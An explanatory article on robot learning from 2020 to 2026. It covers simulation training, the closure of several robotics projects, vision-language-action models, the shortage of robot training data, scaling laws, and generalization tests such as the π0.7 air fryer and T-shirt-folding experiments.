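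In 2020 the group trained a policy entirely on simulated hard ground, and ANYmal then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and a stream. Two years later, Miki, Lee and colleagues reported in *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild* that it had hiked up and down a Swiss mountain in about the time recommended for people, though a person still told it which way to go.

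Two-legged robots followed. The RAI Institute, an American robotics laboratory, describes a policy that learned athletic movements from recordings of people and about 150 million simulator runs, then worked on the real robot without any practice on it. According to Understanding AI, the fastest humanoid at the 2025 games in Beijing took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres, and a year later the winner was faster than any human sprinter. Unitree's humanoids walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs at China's televised Spring Festival show in 2025, and did backflips at the 2026 show.

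One reason for the difference is that a walking robot mostly has to predict its own body. Its makers know how long and heavy each leg is, and the ground usually stays where it is. The unknowns can be reduced to a few numbers, such as friction and the slope of the ground, which randomization can cover. Small errors also matter less in walking. If a foot slips by a centimetre, the next step can correct it, and many different footholds would work.

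To handle an object, a robot must predict the behavior of something its makers did not build. The object stays still while the sideways force on it is below μN, the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together, and slides once the force exceeds that. A 5% error in μ can therefore make the robot drop a can it should have held firmly. Fingers also make and break contact in many places at once, and each change can affect everything that follows.

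Simulators cope with this by simplifying. The one OpenAI used lets solid objects sink slightly into each other under pressure. The team's virtual Rubik's Cube jammed when its pieces were perfectly square, so the team bevelled their edges by 1.4 millimetres. It relied on randomization to cover the difference in friction instead of trying to match the real cube. Simulating this one object took a great deal of work, and a kitchen contains hundreds of objects.

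Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. A simulator needs six numbers to place a rigid can, three for its position and three for its orientation. It needs 7,500 to describe a towel as a grid of 50 by 50 points, three for each point, and it also has to work out how the towel stretches, folds and rubs against itself. Varying the friction doesn't help much if the simulated towel folds in ways that no real towel would.

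The difference is one of degree, though. The Rubik's Cube hand worked some of the time, and simulated handling has improved since. Robotics and Automation News reports that the Allen Institute for AI has trained robots entirely in simulation to perform real tasks without extra training, which it credits to larger and more varied simulated environments. That is good evidence that handling doesn't always need real practice, but it doesn't show that simulation works for towels or wet cups.

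### OpenAI, Everyday Robots and Rethink Robotics

While these methods were improving, three prominent robotics efforts ended. The first was Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks had co-founded and which closed in October 2018. Its best-known product was Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that a worker could teach by moving its arms. The chief executive, Scott Eckert, said the company closed because sales had been lower than expected, it was short of cash, and a buyer had pulled out at the last minute.

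Baxter also sold poorly because it was too imprecise for many factory jobs. The springs in its joints made it safer to stand next to but less accurate than arms from rivals such as Universal Robots. Baxter did not depend on deep learning, so its failure is weak evidence about whether robots can learn.

OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research in October 2020, a year after the Rubik's Cube result, but the news came out only the following summer. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said that progress was fast wherever data was plentiful, and that robotics didn't have enough. OpenAI added that other work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, was advancing its research faster. Zaremba also said that a robotics company would have carried on, and that he still believed in the approach. OpenAI had an unusually attractive alternative, having released the language model GPT-3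 a few months before the decision. Of the three closures, this one is the best evidence of a technical obstacle, although robotics was still progressing, more slowly than language models.

Google's Everyday Robots had more time and more machines. It began inside X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious projects, which argued that robots for homes and offices "can't be programmed: they have to learn". Its one-armed robots on wheels wiped tables and sorted rubbish in Google's offices. Strategic Finance quoted X as saying in 2021 that a skill that had once taken seven robots more than three months to learn now took less than a day. That time excluded most of the practice, which had moved into simulation. Each night, tens of thousands of simulated robots sorted waste in a virtual office, and real robots then refined the skills learned there.

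Hans Peter Brondmo, who ran the project, has said it simulated 240 million robot runs in a single year. In the team's tests, the real robots eventually sorted about 84% of items correctly. The RAI Institute's athletic policy needed fewer simulated runs and no real-world practice. The two projects may define a "run" differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the other evidence that handling objects is harder to learn in simulation than movement.

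Alphabet closed Everyday Robots as a separate company in early 2023, soon after announcing 12,000 job cuts. It attributed the closure to budget cuts and gave no technical reason. Brondmo later acknowledged that the work was expensive and had a long way to go, but wrote that the decision shocked everyone involved. An 84% success rate must have made the project harder to defend, since offices can hire cleaners who do better. The closure is still weak evidence that learning had stalled, because the robots were improving when their funding ended, as was DARPA's self-driving vehicle when it lost funding in 1988.

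Some of the staff and technology moved to Google's research division, which was starting to train single models on data from many tasks and robots. Sergey Levine, the first author of the arm farm paper, later co-founded Physical Intelligence with Karol Hausman, who had also worked at Google. OpenAI has been hiring roboticists again, including Benjie Holson, who used to work at X.

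## Robot foundation models and the shortage of training data, 2022 to 2026

Google could train one model on many tasks early on because it had Everyday Robots' machines. For RT-1, which came out in December 2022, people remotely controlled 13 of these robots over 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 tasks.

RT-2 followed in July 2023 and used the same recordings. Google's researchers started from a vision-language model, a network that had learned from pictures and text on the web to answer questions about images, and taught it to produce robot movements as well. That made RT-2 the first VLA. In Google's tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it succeeded about 62% of the time, against 32% for RT-1. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind explained in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that if someone says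 "I'm thirsty", such a model can infer that they probably want a drink and work out the steps, which a programmer previously had to write. But pictures from the web contain no arm movements, so RT-2 had learned more about objects than RT-1 but no new motions.

Training on more motions required recordings from more robots, so in October 2023 a group of laboratories pooled theirs as Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of over a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. A year later Physical Intelligence trained its first model, π0, on part of that dataset and about 10,000 hours of its own recordings.

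### How a VLA turns pictures and words into movement

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. The robots have two arms and three cameras, one on the head and one at each wrist. The software cuts the camera images into small patches and the robot's instruction into words or parts of words, then turns each piece into a list of numbers called a token. A pretrained vision-language model processes all the tokens together. In each layer, a token can take in information from the others. If the instruction is "put a can on the table", this can link the patches that show the can to the word "can".

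A second network, the action expert, produces the movement. It receives the current positions of the joints and, at every layer, the vision-language model's results. It outputs an action chunk, here the next 50 positions of every joint and gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again. Chunks make the motion smoother and give a slow network time to finish its next calculation. But the robot doesn't use its cameras while carrying out a chunk, so if the can slips just after one has begun, the robot won't react until the next.

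RT-2 produced movements as tokens, the way a chatbot produces words, and had no action expert. Google's researchers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step a token. If a hand can move up to 10 cm in either direction, one step is about 0.8 mm. The method needs no extra network, but the model has to produce the tokens one after another. A two-armed robot with six joints and a gripper on each arm needs 14 numbers for each moment, so a chunk of 50 moments takes 700 tokens.

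Wu and colleagues use flow matching, which produces all the numbers in a chunk together. In training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε, and blends them:

A_s = s × A + (1 − s) × ε

where s is between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend along with the pictures and the instruction, and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement.

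In an invented example with a single joint, the demonstrator moved the joint to 0.6 and the noise is −0.4. With s = 0.25, the blend is −0.15, and the correct output is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1. When the robot works on its own, there is no demonstrated movement, so the software starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a tenth of the network's output. If it starts at −0.4 and the network is right every time, ten steps bring it to 0.6.

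Starting from noise helps because demonstrators don't all do a task the same way. If half of them reach round a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that has learned the average will reach straight into the bottle. With flow matching, some random starts lead left and others lead right. Physical Intelligence trains its models with compressed tokens and flow matching at the same time, as Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues explain in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

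### The 100,000-year data gap

The recordings used to train these models were still tiny compared with the text and pictures on the web. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data for a large vision-language model, whereas the largest set of teleoperated demonstrations then reported came to about one year. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, credited the estimate to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence.

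Goldberg's editorial doesn't show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word. That is 390 tokens a minute, or about 205 million a year for a reader who never sleeps. In 100,000 years the reader would get through

100,000 × 205 million ≈ 20 trillion tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 73,000 years, so Goldberg's figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. He counted text and images in the editorial, but only text in his comments to The Robot Report for *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

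He added that, at current rates of collection, a general-purpose robot would be available in 100,000 years. This was partly a joke, and collection soon sped up. Three months later, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours (31 years) of recorded handling. The startup was adding 10,000 hours a week, a rate at which collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. Generalist's *GEN-1* put the total at more than 500,000 hours (57 years) by April 2026. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model, Dyna-2, whose developers used a million hours (114 years) of human video.

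These hours don't close the gap Goldberg described, because he was counting data from robots. Generalist's hours come from people wearing recording devices, and Dyna-2's come from people being filmed. Wu and colleagues had about 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, of data from robots. The gap is now a factor of 900 if data from people is as useful as data from robots, and as much as 40,000 if it isn't.

Comparing robot data with text by the hour also treats an hour of movement and an hour of reading as equivalent, which they aren't. Successive pictures from a robot's camera are nearly identical, while successive words usually aren't. The essay *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* therefore counts only one useful token per picture, at ten pictures a second, and calculates that a robot would need over 6,000 years to collect 2 trillion tokens. The comparison reverses, however, when measured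 in raw data. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as writing that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. At that rate, a child takes in as much data as one of those models in about a month.

Neither measure captures variety, which probably matters most. Goldberg says Ambi's machines have collected 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more hours than the largest set of demonstrations he cites, but it is unlikely to teach a robot to fold a towel. A VLA also gets much of its knowledge of objects and language from the web, so it doesn't have to learn everything from movement. The 100,000-year figure illustrates how scarce robot data is, but it is a poor estimate of how much a robot needs.

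### Where the data comes from

Teleoperation gives the cleanest data, because the computer records exactly what the robot's own motors did. It is also slow. Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of work yields eight hours of data. Generalist says operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, see it poorly and have to cope with delays, so their demonstrations are slower and less fluid than work done by hand.

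Wearable grippers collect training data without a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes Generalist's "data hands", pincers that a person wears while doing manual tasks. They record small movements and what is near the pincers. The wearer can feel the object and work at a natural speed, and the device costs much less than a robot. But Kareer and colleagues point out that such devices get in the way of normal work. The recordings also leave out the robot's arm, the same omission that made Liang and colleagues' refrigerator robot bump into things.

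Video of people is the cheapest source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of it, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from ordinary video. Researchers have had more success with egocentric video, recorded by a camera on the person's head, and hand-tracking software. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands and 135 with a robot. Two hours of robot data plus one of human data also gave better results than three hours of robot data. In another experiment, too high a share of human data made the robot perform worse. A hand has more fingers than most grippers, and the video doesn't show how hard the hand is squeezing.

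Robots can practise cheaply in simulation, but the gap between simulated and real performance is widest when they handle objects. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it.

The remaining source of training data is robots already in commercial use. Their data is almost free, since customers are paying for the work, and it includes the failures that happen in real work. Industry has plenty of robots, but most repeat one motion all day and save little of their data. The varied recordings needed to train a general-purpose robot would have to come from general-purpose robots, which don't exist yet.

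### Physical Intelligence's experiment with human video

In December 2025, Kareer and colleagues reported a test of how much a robot could learn from egocentric video. People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while repeating four chores, for 14 hours in all. Software worked out the position of each hand, and the researchers treated the person as one more type of robot. They fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a VLA meant for homes it hasn't seen, on an equal mixture of these videos and robot recordings of the most similar tasks.

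The robot recordings always lacked something that the videos of people showed. For example, the recordings showed robots packing eggs into cartons, but only the videos showed anyone sorting eggs by colour.

| Chore | What only the videos showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
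| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | The sorting rule | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates. The third gives the share of objects the robot put in the right place. The fourth gives its sorting accuracy, which would be about 50% if the robot placed objects at random.

More surprisingly, adding human video didn't help when Kareer and colleagues repeated the test with versions of the model that had no robot pretraining, or only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. The benefit appeared as the variety increased and was largest when the pretraining also included other types of robot. With little pretraining, images of people and of robots produced quite separate patterns of activity in the network. These patterns overlapped after more pretraining. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) compares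 learning from human video with abilities that appear in language models only above a certain size.

This is good evidence that a robot can learn to follow a new rule or work in a new room from a few hours of video, but weaker evidence that video can replace robot data. The people in the videos repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view, which is unlike everyday life, and the robot still had to learn when to open and close its gripper from robot data. On the table-clearing task, the robot scored 25% with human data and 65% with a comparable amount of data from the target robot.

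Other groups have since got large benefits from human data without pretraining on robot data, which seems to contradict the result. The most likely explanation is the amount of human data. Kareer and colleagues used 14 hours of video at the last stage of training, while Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, started training with more than 20,000 hours. To adapt the model to their robot, Zheng and colleagues then needed only four hours of robot recordings and 50 hours of recordings of people doing the same tasks at matching tables.

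### Does performance improve predictably with more data?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how far a model's error will fall as its data, size or computing power grows. Such formulas gave AI companies the confidence to spend heavily on language models, and Generalist says it was the first to find one for robots. Its engineers pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different portions of their data and fine-tuned each version on the same 16 sets of tasks. They then measured how far the model's predicted movements were from the ones people had actually made. The error followed a power law:

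L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that the engineers fitted to the results. The model had to be big enough, though. Versions with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept getting better.

α determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error by a given proportion. *WorldToken* (2026), a study of imitation learning, found exponents between about 0.15 and 0.21, depending on the size of the model. At 0.21, doubling the data cuts the error by 14%, and halving the error takes 27 times as much data. At 0.15, halving it takes about 100 times as much. If these exponents applied to Generalist's model, which is only a guess, going from 57 years of data to 100,000 years would reduce its error to between a third and a fifth of its current level.

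Several other groups reported similar curves in 2026. Zheng and colleagues increased the amount of human video, as did *HumanScale*, *Motus2* and *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*. Wu and colleagues increased the amount of teleoperated robot data.

| Work | Hours of pretraining data | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist (GEN-0) | Portions of 270,000 | Prediction error; success on real robots |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Prediction error; average score on five real tasks, at every step |
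| *HumanScale* | 100 to 5,000 | Prediction error after training on robot data |
| *Motus2* | 2,000 to 20,000 | Prediction error |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 0 to 7,831 | Success on four real tasks, at every step |
| Wu and colleagues | 3,000 to 20,000 | Success on real robots |

In most of the human-video studies, the error fell by about the same amount with every doubling of the data. Zheng and colleagues' fit has an R² of 0.998 (1 would be exact), but it is based on only five data points. This trend also can't continue forever, because the error would eventually have to fall below zero.

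Prediction error also doesn't measure whether a robot finishes its task, which is what its owner cares about. It averages over every moment of a recording, whereas a task can depend on the half-second in which the fingers close. The test also always starts from situations a human demonstrator got into, while a working robot has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. In *WorldToken*, more data improved both the error and the success rate, but bigger models gained a clearer lead in prediction without a matching lead in finished tasks, so a company that judged them by error alone would have overrated them.

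So the rows that report success on real robots matter most, and they are encouraging. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* has one of the cleaner designs. It varied only the amount of human video and kept the robot data, the number of training steps and the fine-tuning the same. The success rate was still rising at the largest amount of video. Each task had only 20 trials, so the results are much better evidence for the direction of the trend than for its exact shape.

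Wu and colleagues found no sign that performance was levelling off at 20,000 hours of training data, but their finished model still failed most of its real-world trials. They fine-tuned it on 130 demonstrations of each of 100 tabletop tasks, then tested it on four types of robot. Its average success rate was 17%, the highest of the models they compared, with π0.5 at 13%. The same model scored 87 to 89% on a set of simulated tasks, which is a reason to be wary of robot results that come only from simulation.

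GEN-1 is the strongest case for the other view. Generalist pretrained it only on data from wearable devices, then trained it on about one hour of robot data per task. Its success rate averaged 99% on three tasks (folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners), compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version without pretraining. GEN-1 also folded a box in 12 seconds instead of 34, and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help.

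The 19% and the 64% are good evidence that pretraining on human movements works. The step from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. Between the two models, Generalist roughly doubled its data, but it also added reinforcement learning, a new form of human guidance and a better way of running the model, so the extra data may account for only part of the improvement. The company picked the tasks, and it says that others it tried didn't reach 99%. (Generalist has since announced a successor, GEN-1.5.)

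Pretraining probably helps most where demonstrations are scarce. *ScaleVLA* (2026) compared vision-language models of different sizes as the starting point for a vision-language-action model (VLA). With only five demonstrations per task, going from 2 billion parameters to 552 billion raised success on one simulated test from 39% to 77%. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared four policies on a cheap real arm that had to pick up an object and put it down. A pretrained VLA was far ahead with a few dozen demonstrations, but a small network with no pretraining did at least as well with a hundred or more. A factory that needs one motion may therefore do better to collect a hundred demonstrations than to use a pretrained model, but a household robot would need that many for every chore.

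### Will more data be enough?

In May 2025 the field's main conference closed with a formal debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a divided community.

Russ Tedrake of MIT, who has argued for large-scale data collection and large pretrained models, told Quanta Magazine that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses". His evidence is that today's robots are very capable when a person teleoperates them. If the hardware is good enough, the missing part is the software. In language and vision, the best software came from training large models on a lot of data, and Goldberg accepts that this approach will eventually work for robots too.

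Tedrake's argument shows that a program could control these robots well, but not that a VLA would become that program if it had more recordings, because the person at the controls draws on a lifetime of handling things. Even researchers who build VLAs think the models need more than scale. In *Robotics*, a talk about their work at Physical Intelligence, Vuong and Springenberg (2025) said that building a model that can do any task on any robot will still take several scientific breakthroughs.

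Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics considers the premise that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an October article in MIT Technology Review. The best argument for his position is that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force, a point Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, made to Quanta Magazine. A video of someone lifting an egg looks much the same whether the egg is real or solid steel, so a million more such videos wouldn't tell a robot how hard to grip. Parada conceded that even an internet-sized collection of positions would probably not be enough.

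One reply is that Hurst's objection applies only to the present data, since companies can add force sensors to the devices people wear. Parada also said that her team had been surprised by how far robots could get without force sensing, and GEN-1's results suggest the same. Hurst's objection is harder to answer when a model's design wastes the data. *The Imitator Game* (2026) trained policies on paired videos of people and robots and tested them on new tasks. Three policies that received the human video itself improved as the dataset grew, the best from 24% to 33%. π0.5, which received only a written caption of the video, stayed at about 4% as the dataset grew.

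Goldberg disagrees with the data enthusiasts mostly about timing. He doubts that the public and investors will wait for a huge set of demonstrations to be collected. He proposes what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses separate modules for tasks such as locating an object or planning a path, each built on geometry and physics and tested on its own. Engineers would combine these modules with learned parts to make a robot reliable enough to sell. The robot would then collect data while it works, the data would be used to improve it, and the company could move on to a related task. Waymo and Ambi both did this. Ambi's machines went from sorting packages to stacking them, although they still drop a package a few times an hour and need a person's help.

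The weakness of the plan is that a working robot mostly records the job it already does. Ambi needed years of data to move from sorting packages to stacking them, and no obvious series of paid jobs leads from there to kitchen work. Goldberg also made his case just before wearable devices began to supply hundreds of thousands of hours of varied data without relying on robots in paid work. Still, his plan has already produced machines that customers pay for, and his companies' robots learn about failures that no demonstrator would think to record.

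A fair test would repeat Wu and colleagues' 100 tasks with models pretrained on 20,000, 100,000 and a million hours of recordings, keeping everything else the same. If average success rose from 17% to near GEN-1's 99%, Hurst would be wrong about the premise. If it levelled off at 40%, further gains would have to come from something other than more of the same recordings.

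## Coping with new objects, places and tasks, 2023 to 2026

GEN-1 reached 99% on tasks for which Generalist had recorded about an hour of robot data each. A household robot will often lack such recordings, since nobody will have demonstrated every chore in its owner's kitchen with its owner's dishes. It has to generalize, which means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data.

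A robot can generalize well in one respect and badly in another. Suppose a robot with two lightweight arms has learned to fetch a canned drink from one refrigerator.

| What is new | Example | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The same can, in a room with darker walls and a different lamp | Ignore the difference |
| Object | A glass bottle instead of a can | Grip in another place, with another force |
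| Task | Heating soup in a microwave | Put movements together in a new order, or make new ones |
| Robot body | Two long, heavy factory arms | Change nearly every joint angle |

Objects, surroundings, tasks and robot bodies can all change, and several often change together. Another family's kitchen has a new background and mostly new objects, even if the task is the same. Training on pictures from the web had already helped Google's RT-2 with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, but there was less reason to expect it to help with new tasks or new robot bodies.

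### Why high scores on familiar tasks can mislead

Many research groups test their models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They train a model on demonstrations of the tasks, then test it on the same tasks with the objects in slightly different positions. Several models now succeed more than 95% of the time.

A policy can get such a score by memorizing. If the bowl is always within a few centimetres of the same spot, the policy can usually pick it up by roughly repeating the demonstrated motion. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, cites an earlier study, *LIBERO-PRO*, in which models' scores fell from above 90% to almost zero when researchers moved objects, reworded instructions or changed the surroundings.

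A policy may not need the instruction to complete a task. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy called ACT, which has no web pretraining, on 100 demonstrations of each of 28 simulated tasks. Its success rate hardly changed when they replaced the instruction with random English words or removed it. They suspect that ACT ignores instructions. Ignoring instructions works if the objects in front of the robot show which task to do, but it would fail in a kitchen, where the same can might belong on the table or in the bin.

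### Stress tests of released models

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 10,000 variations on the LIBERO tasks. It varies the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background and the image noise. In tests of models such as OpenVLA and π0, moderate changes to the viewpoint or the starting position reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions did much less harm, apparently because the models, like ACT, often ignored them.

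Newer models have similar weaknesses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, disturbed seven models in 22 ways, one at a time and at three strengths, over 93,800 runs. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. π0.5 did best, falling from 97% to 63%. Blocking part of the camera's view caused the largest drop, to about a third of the normal success rate, and adding an object to the table caused the smallest, to 78% of normal. Many of these disturbances, such as blurred images and delayed commands, are equipment faults, so the test measures robustness more than the ability to handle anything new.

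Morgan and colleagues also tested π0.5 on their 28 tasks. Changing colours, textures, lighting or camera position lowered its success rate by 8 to 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 29 for ACT, which is good evidence that web pretraining helps with new backgrounds. But π0.5 was more sensitive to wording, because it does use the instruction. On the two-armed tasks, paraphrasing the instruction without changing its meaning reduced π0.5's successes by 64%, and changing the objects' starting positions reduced them by about half.

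However, π0.5 was weak on these tasks even when nothing had changed, with average success rates of 21% with one arm and 13% with two, compared with 29% and 45% for ACT. The researchers had updated π0.5 on four examples at a time and ACT on 256, which may partly explain π0.5's low success rates. They tested only ACT on a real robot, on five tasks. Its success rates in simulation only roughly predicted those on the real robot, but each change reduced success by about the same proportion in both settings.

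#### New tasks in simulation

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) went further and changed the tasks themselves. They built 270 scenes and ran 12 released models 50 times in each. Some scenes resembled those in LIBERO, on which all the models had trained, in their kinds of object, layout and instruction. The others contained objects, layouts or combinations of steps that LIBERO doesn't include.

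| Ability the scenes tested | Average, LIBERO-like | Average, new | π0.5, LIBERO-like | π0.5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | 45% | 8% | 71% | 49% |
| Understanding wording | 33% | 7% | 67% | 43% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 8% | 68% | 46% |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 8% | 48% | 47% |
| Choosing actions | 35% | 8% | 75% | 66% |
| Combining several skills | 28% | 3% | 55% | 22% |
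| All six | 33% | 7% | 64% | 46% |

SimpleVLA-RL scored 99% on LIBERO but only 12% on the LIBERO-like scenes and 1% on the new ones. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded at a new combination of skills. π0.5 did far better than the rest, but its performance also fell most on tasks that required combining skills.

Xiao and colleagues stopped each run after 1.1 times as many steps as people needed on average, so a slow but competent policy would have failed. This strict limit may help explain the low scores on the LIBERO-like scenes, but it explains less of the drop from those scenes to the new ones.

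They then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of scenes in which all 12 models had failed every time. Its success rate on similar scenes held out of training rose by 72 percentage points. So the model could learn these tasks but had lacked examples. That is encouraging for anyone who can collect the examples, but self-driving teams spent years fixing one odd situation after another in this way. This final test included only six scenes.

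Kim reports the most extreme drop: NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned on LIBERO tasks, succeeded 97.65% of the time on LIBERO but in none of 68 industrial scenes in another simulator. This result is much weaker evidence than the others because all seven models Kim tried in the second simulator scored zero, which can come from a mistake in connecting the models to it. Kim also works for the company behind the second test.

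#### Words and distances

Driving a robot around requires no gripping, so it is a simpler test of whether a model can connect words to movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (November 2026) fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and ACT to steer a simulated mobile robot. GR00T performed well with new scenes, camera angles and starting positions, succeeding at least about 70% of the time.

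None of the five models handled distances or angles that were absent from training, as in "Move 2.5 meters forward", even though stopping within half a metre of the right spot counted as success. They had been trained to drive to ten kinds of object, and usually failed when asked to drive to an eleventh, such as a sofa. All five failed when the target was the Finnish flag. Four of them contain a vision-language model that had very probably learned what the flag looks like, but this knowledge didn't help them steer to it. The models did a little better when an instruction named familiar targets in a new order. π0.5 set off in the right order, though it didn't always complete the sequence.

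These studies test models that researchers can download, mostly after fine-tuning them on narrow sets of simulated tasks. The strongest of these models, π0.5, dates from April 2025. None of the studies tests the newer π0.7 from Physical Intelligence or GEN-1.5 from Generalist. The studies are good evidence about the models a company could download and adapt in 2026, but not about the best models of that year.

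### Chores in unfamiliar homes

Even π0.5 looks better in tests by its maker, Physical Intelligence. The company put robots running π0.5 into homes that were not in the training data and had them put away dishes, make beds and clear bedroom floors. The robots adjusted when people interfered with them. In scored tests, π0.5 succeeded at 83% of the steps in cleaning chores and put 94% of the requested objects into a drawer, including kinds of object that were not in its robot data.

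The company then retrained the model without particular parts of its data. Leaving out web pictures and text barely changed the score on the cleaning chores (82%) but reduced success with the unfamiliar objects to 74%. Leaving out recordings from stationary robots in many other homes reduced the two scores to 57% and 31%. The mobile robots had supplied only about 400 hours of data.

Performance also rose steadily with the number of places in the training data. After training in about 100 places, π0.5 did these chores nearly as well in a new place as a model that had trained there. The variety of training places probably also explains much of the contrast with the simulated tests, where π0.5 had adapted to only LIBERO's few tabletops.

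But the chores themselves were familiar, and Physical Intelligence wrote that new skills weren't the goal. The percentages also count individual steps, such as each dish that reached the sink, so the share of chores the robots completed without a mistake would be lower.

### A new robot body

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, was aimed at new skills. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*) wanted to train it on nearly everything the company's robots had recorded, including slow attempts and failures. A model that copied all of this would also copy the mistakes, so they labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the moments when the robot was making a mistake. When the robot is working, its software always requests quality 5 and no mistakes.

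On a laundry task, the model with labels kept improving as the researchers added demonstrations of lower and lower quality, while a model without labels could get worse.

π0.7 can also take a picture as an instruction. A second model, built from an image generator, draws what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later, such as a shirt with one side folded over. π0.7 then works out the movements that would lead there. The software requests a new picture for each step of the task, or after four seconds if the step is still going on.

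The hardest test on a new robot body was folding T-shirts. Ai and colleagues had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms and never on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, heavier industrial arms. With the UR5e pair, π0.7 folded a shirt that started flat on the table in 80% of trials. It also used a grip that suits the larger arms better. People operating the small robot had often tilted the gripper to hold the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above.

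For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried to fold shirts with the UR5e arms by remote control. They knew the small robot well but had never folded shirts with the larger UR5e. Each made three attempts without practice, and together they succeeded 80.6% of the time.

The match is less exact than it looks. Thirty attempts can't produce a success rate of 80.6%, so one of the published numbers must be slightly off. Ai and colleagues also don't state how many trials the robot had. If it had 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. Even 56% would be remarkable for a robot with no folding data of its own.

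### The air fryer

The best-known result for π0.7 is cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had recorded no demonstrations. Accounts of it often treat three experiments with different amounts of human help as one.

In the first, the robot's only instruction was to load a sweet potato into the air fryer. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish.

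In the second, a person talked the robot through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", and it did much better. The robot still had to understand each instruction and make the movements. But the person supplied the plan and decided when to start the next step, so the robot was not working autonomously.

For the third, the researchers used the coach's instructions from several such sessions to train another part of the software, which then gave the instructions itself. The robot loaded the air fryer alone about as well as it had with a coach. This saved effort because nobody had to steer the robot's arms to teach it, but people still had to coach it through this particular task before it could work alone.

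The wording of instructions matters a great deal in such experiments. Lucy Xiaoyang Shi, a researcher on the project, said an early air fryer test succeeded only 5% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. After the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task, the success rate was 95%. Shi blamed the team for "not being good at prompt engineering."

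Only the explanation had changed, so the model must already have been capable of the movements, and the first wording had failed to bring them out. This makes low scores on new tasks harder to interpret, because some may come from poor instructions. The 95% is also harder to interpret, because the team kept rewording until the robot succeeded at this one task. The paper on π0.7 doesn't include either figure. A household robot would have to understand its owner's instructions the first time, however they were worded.

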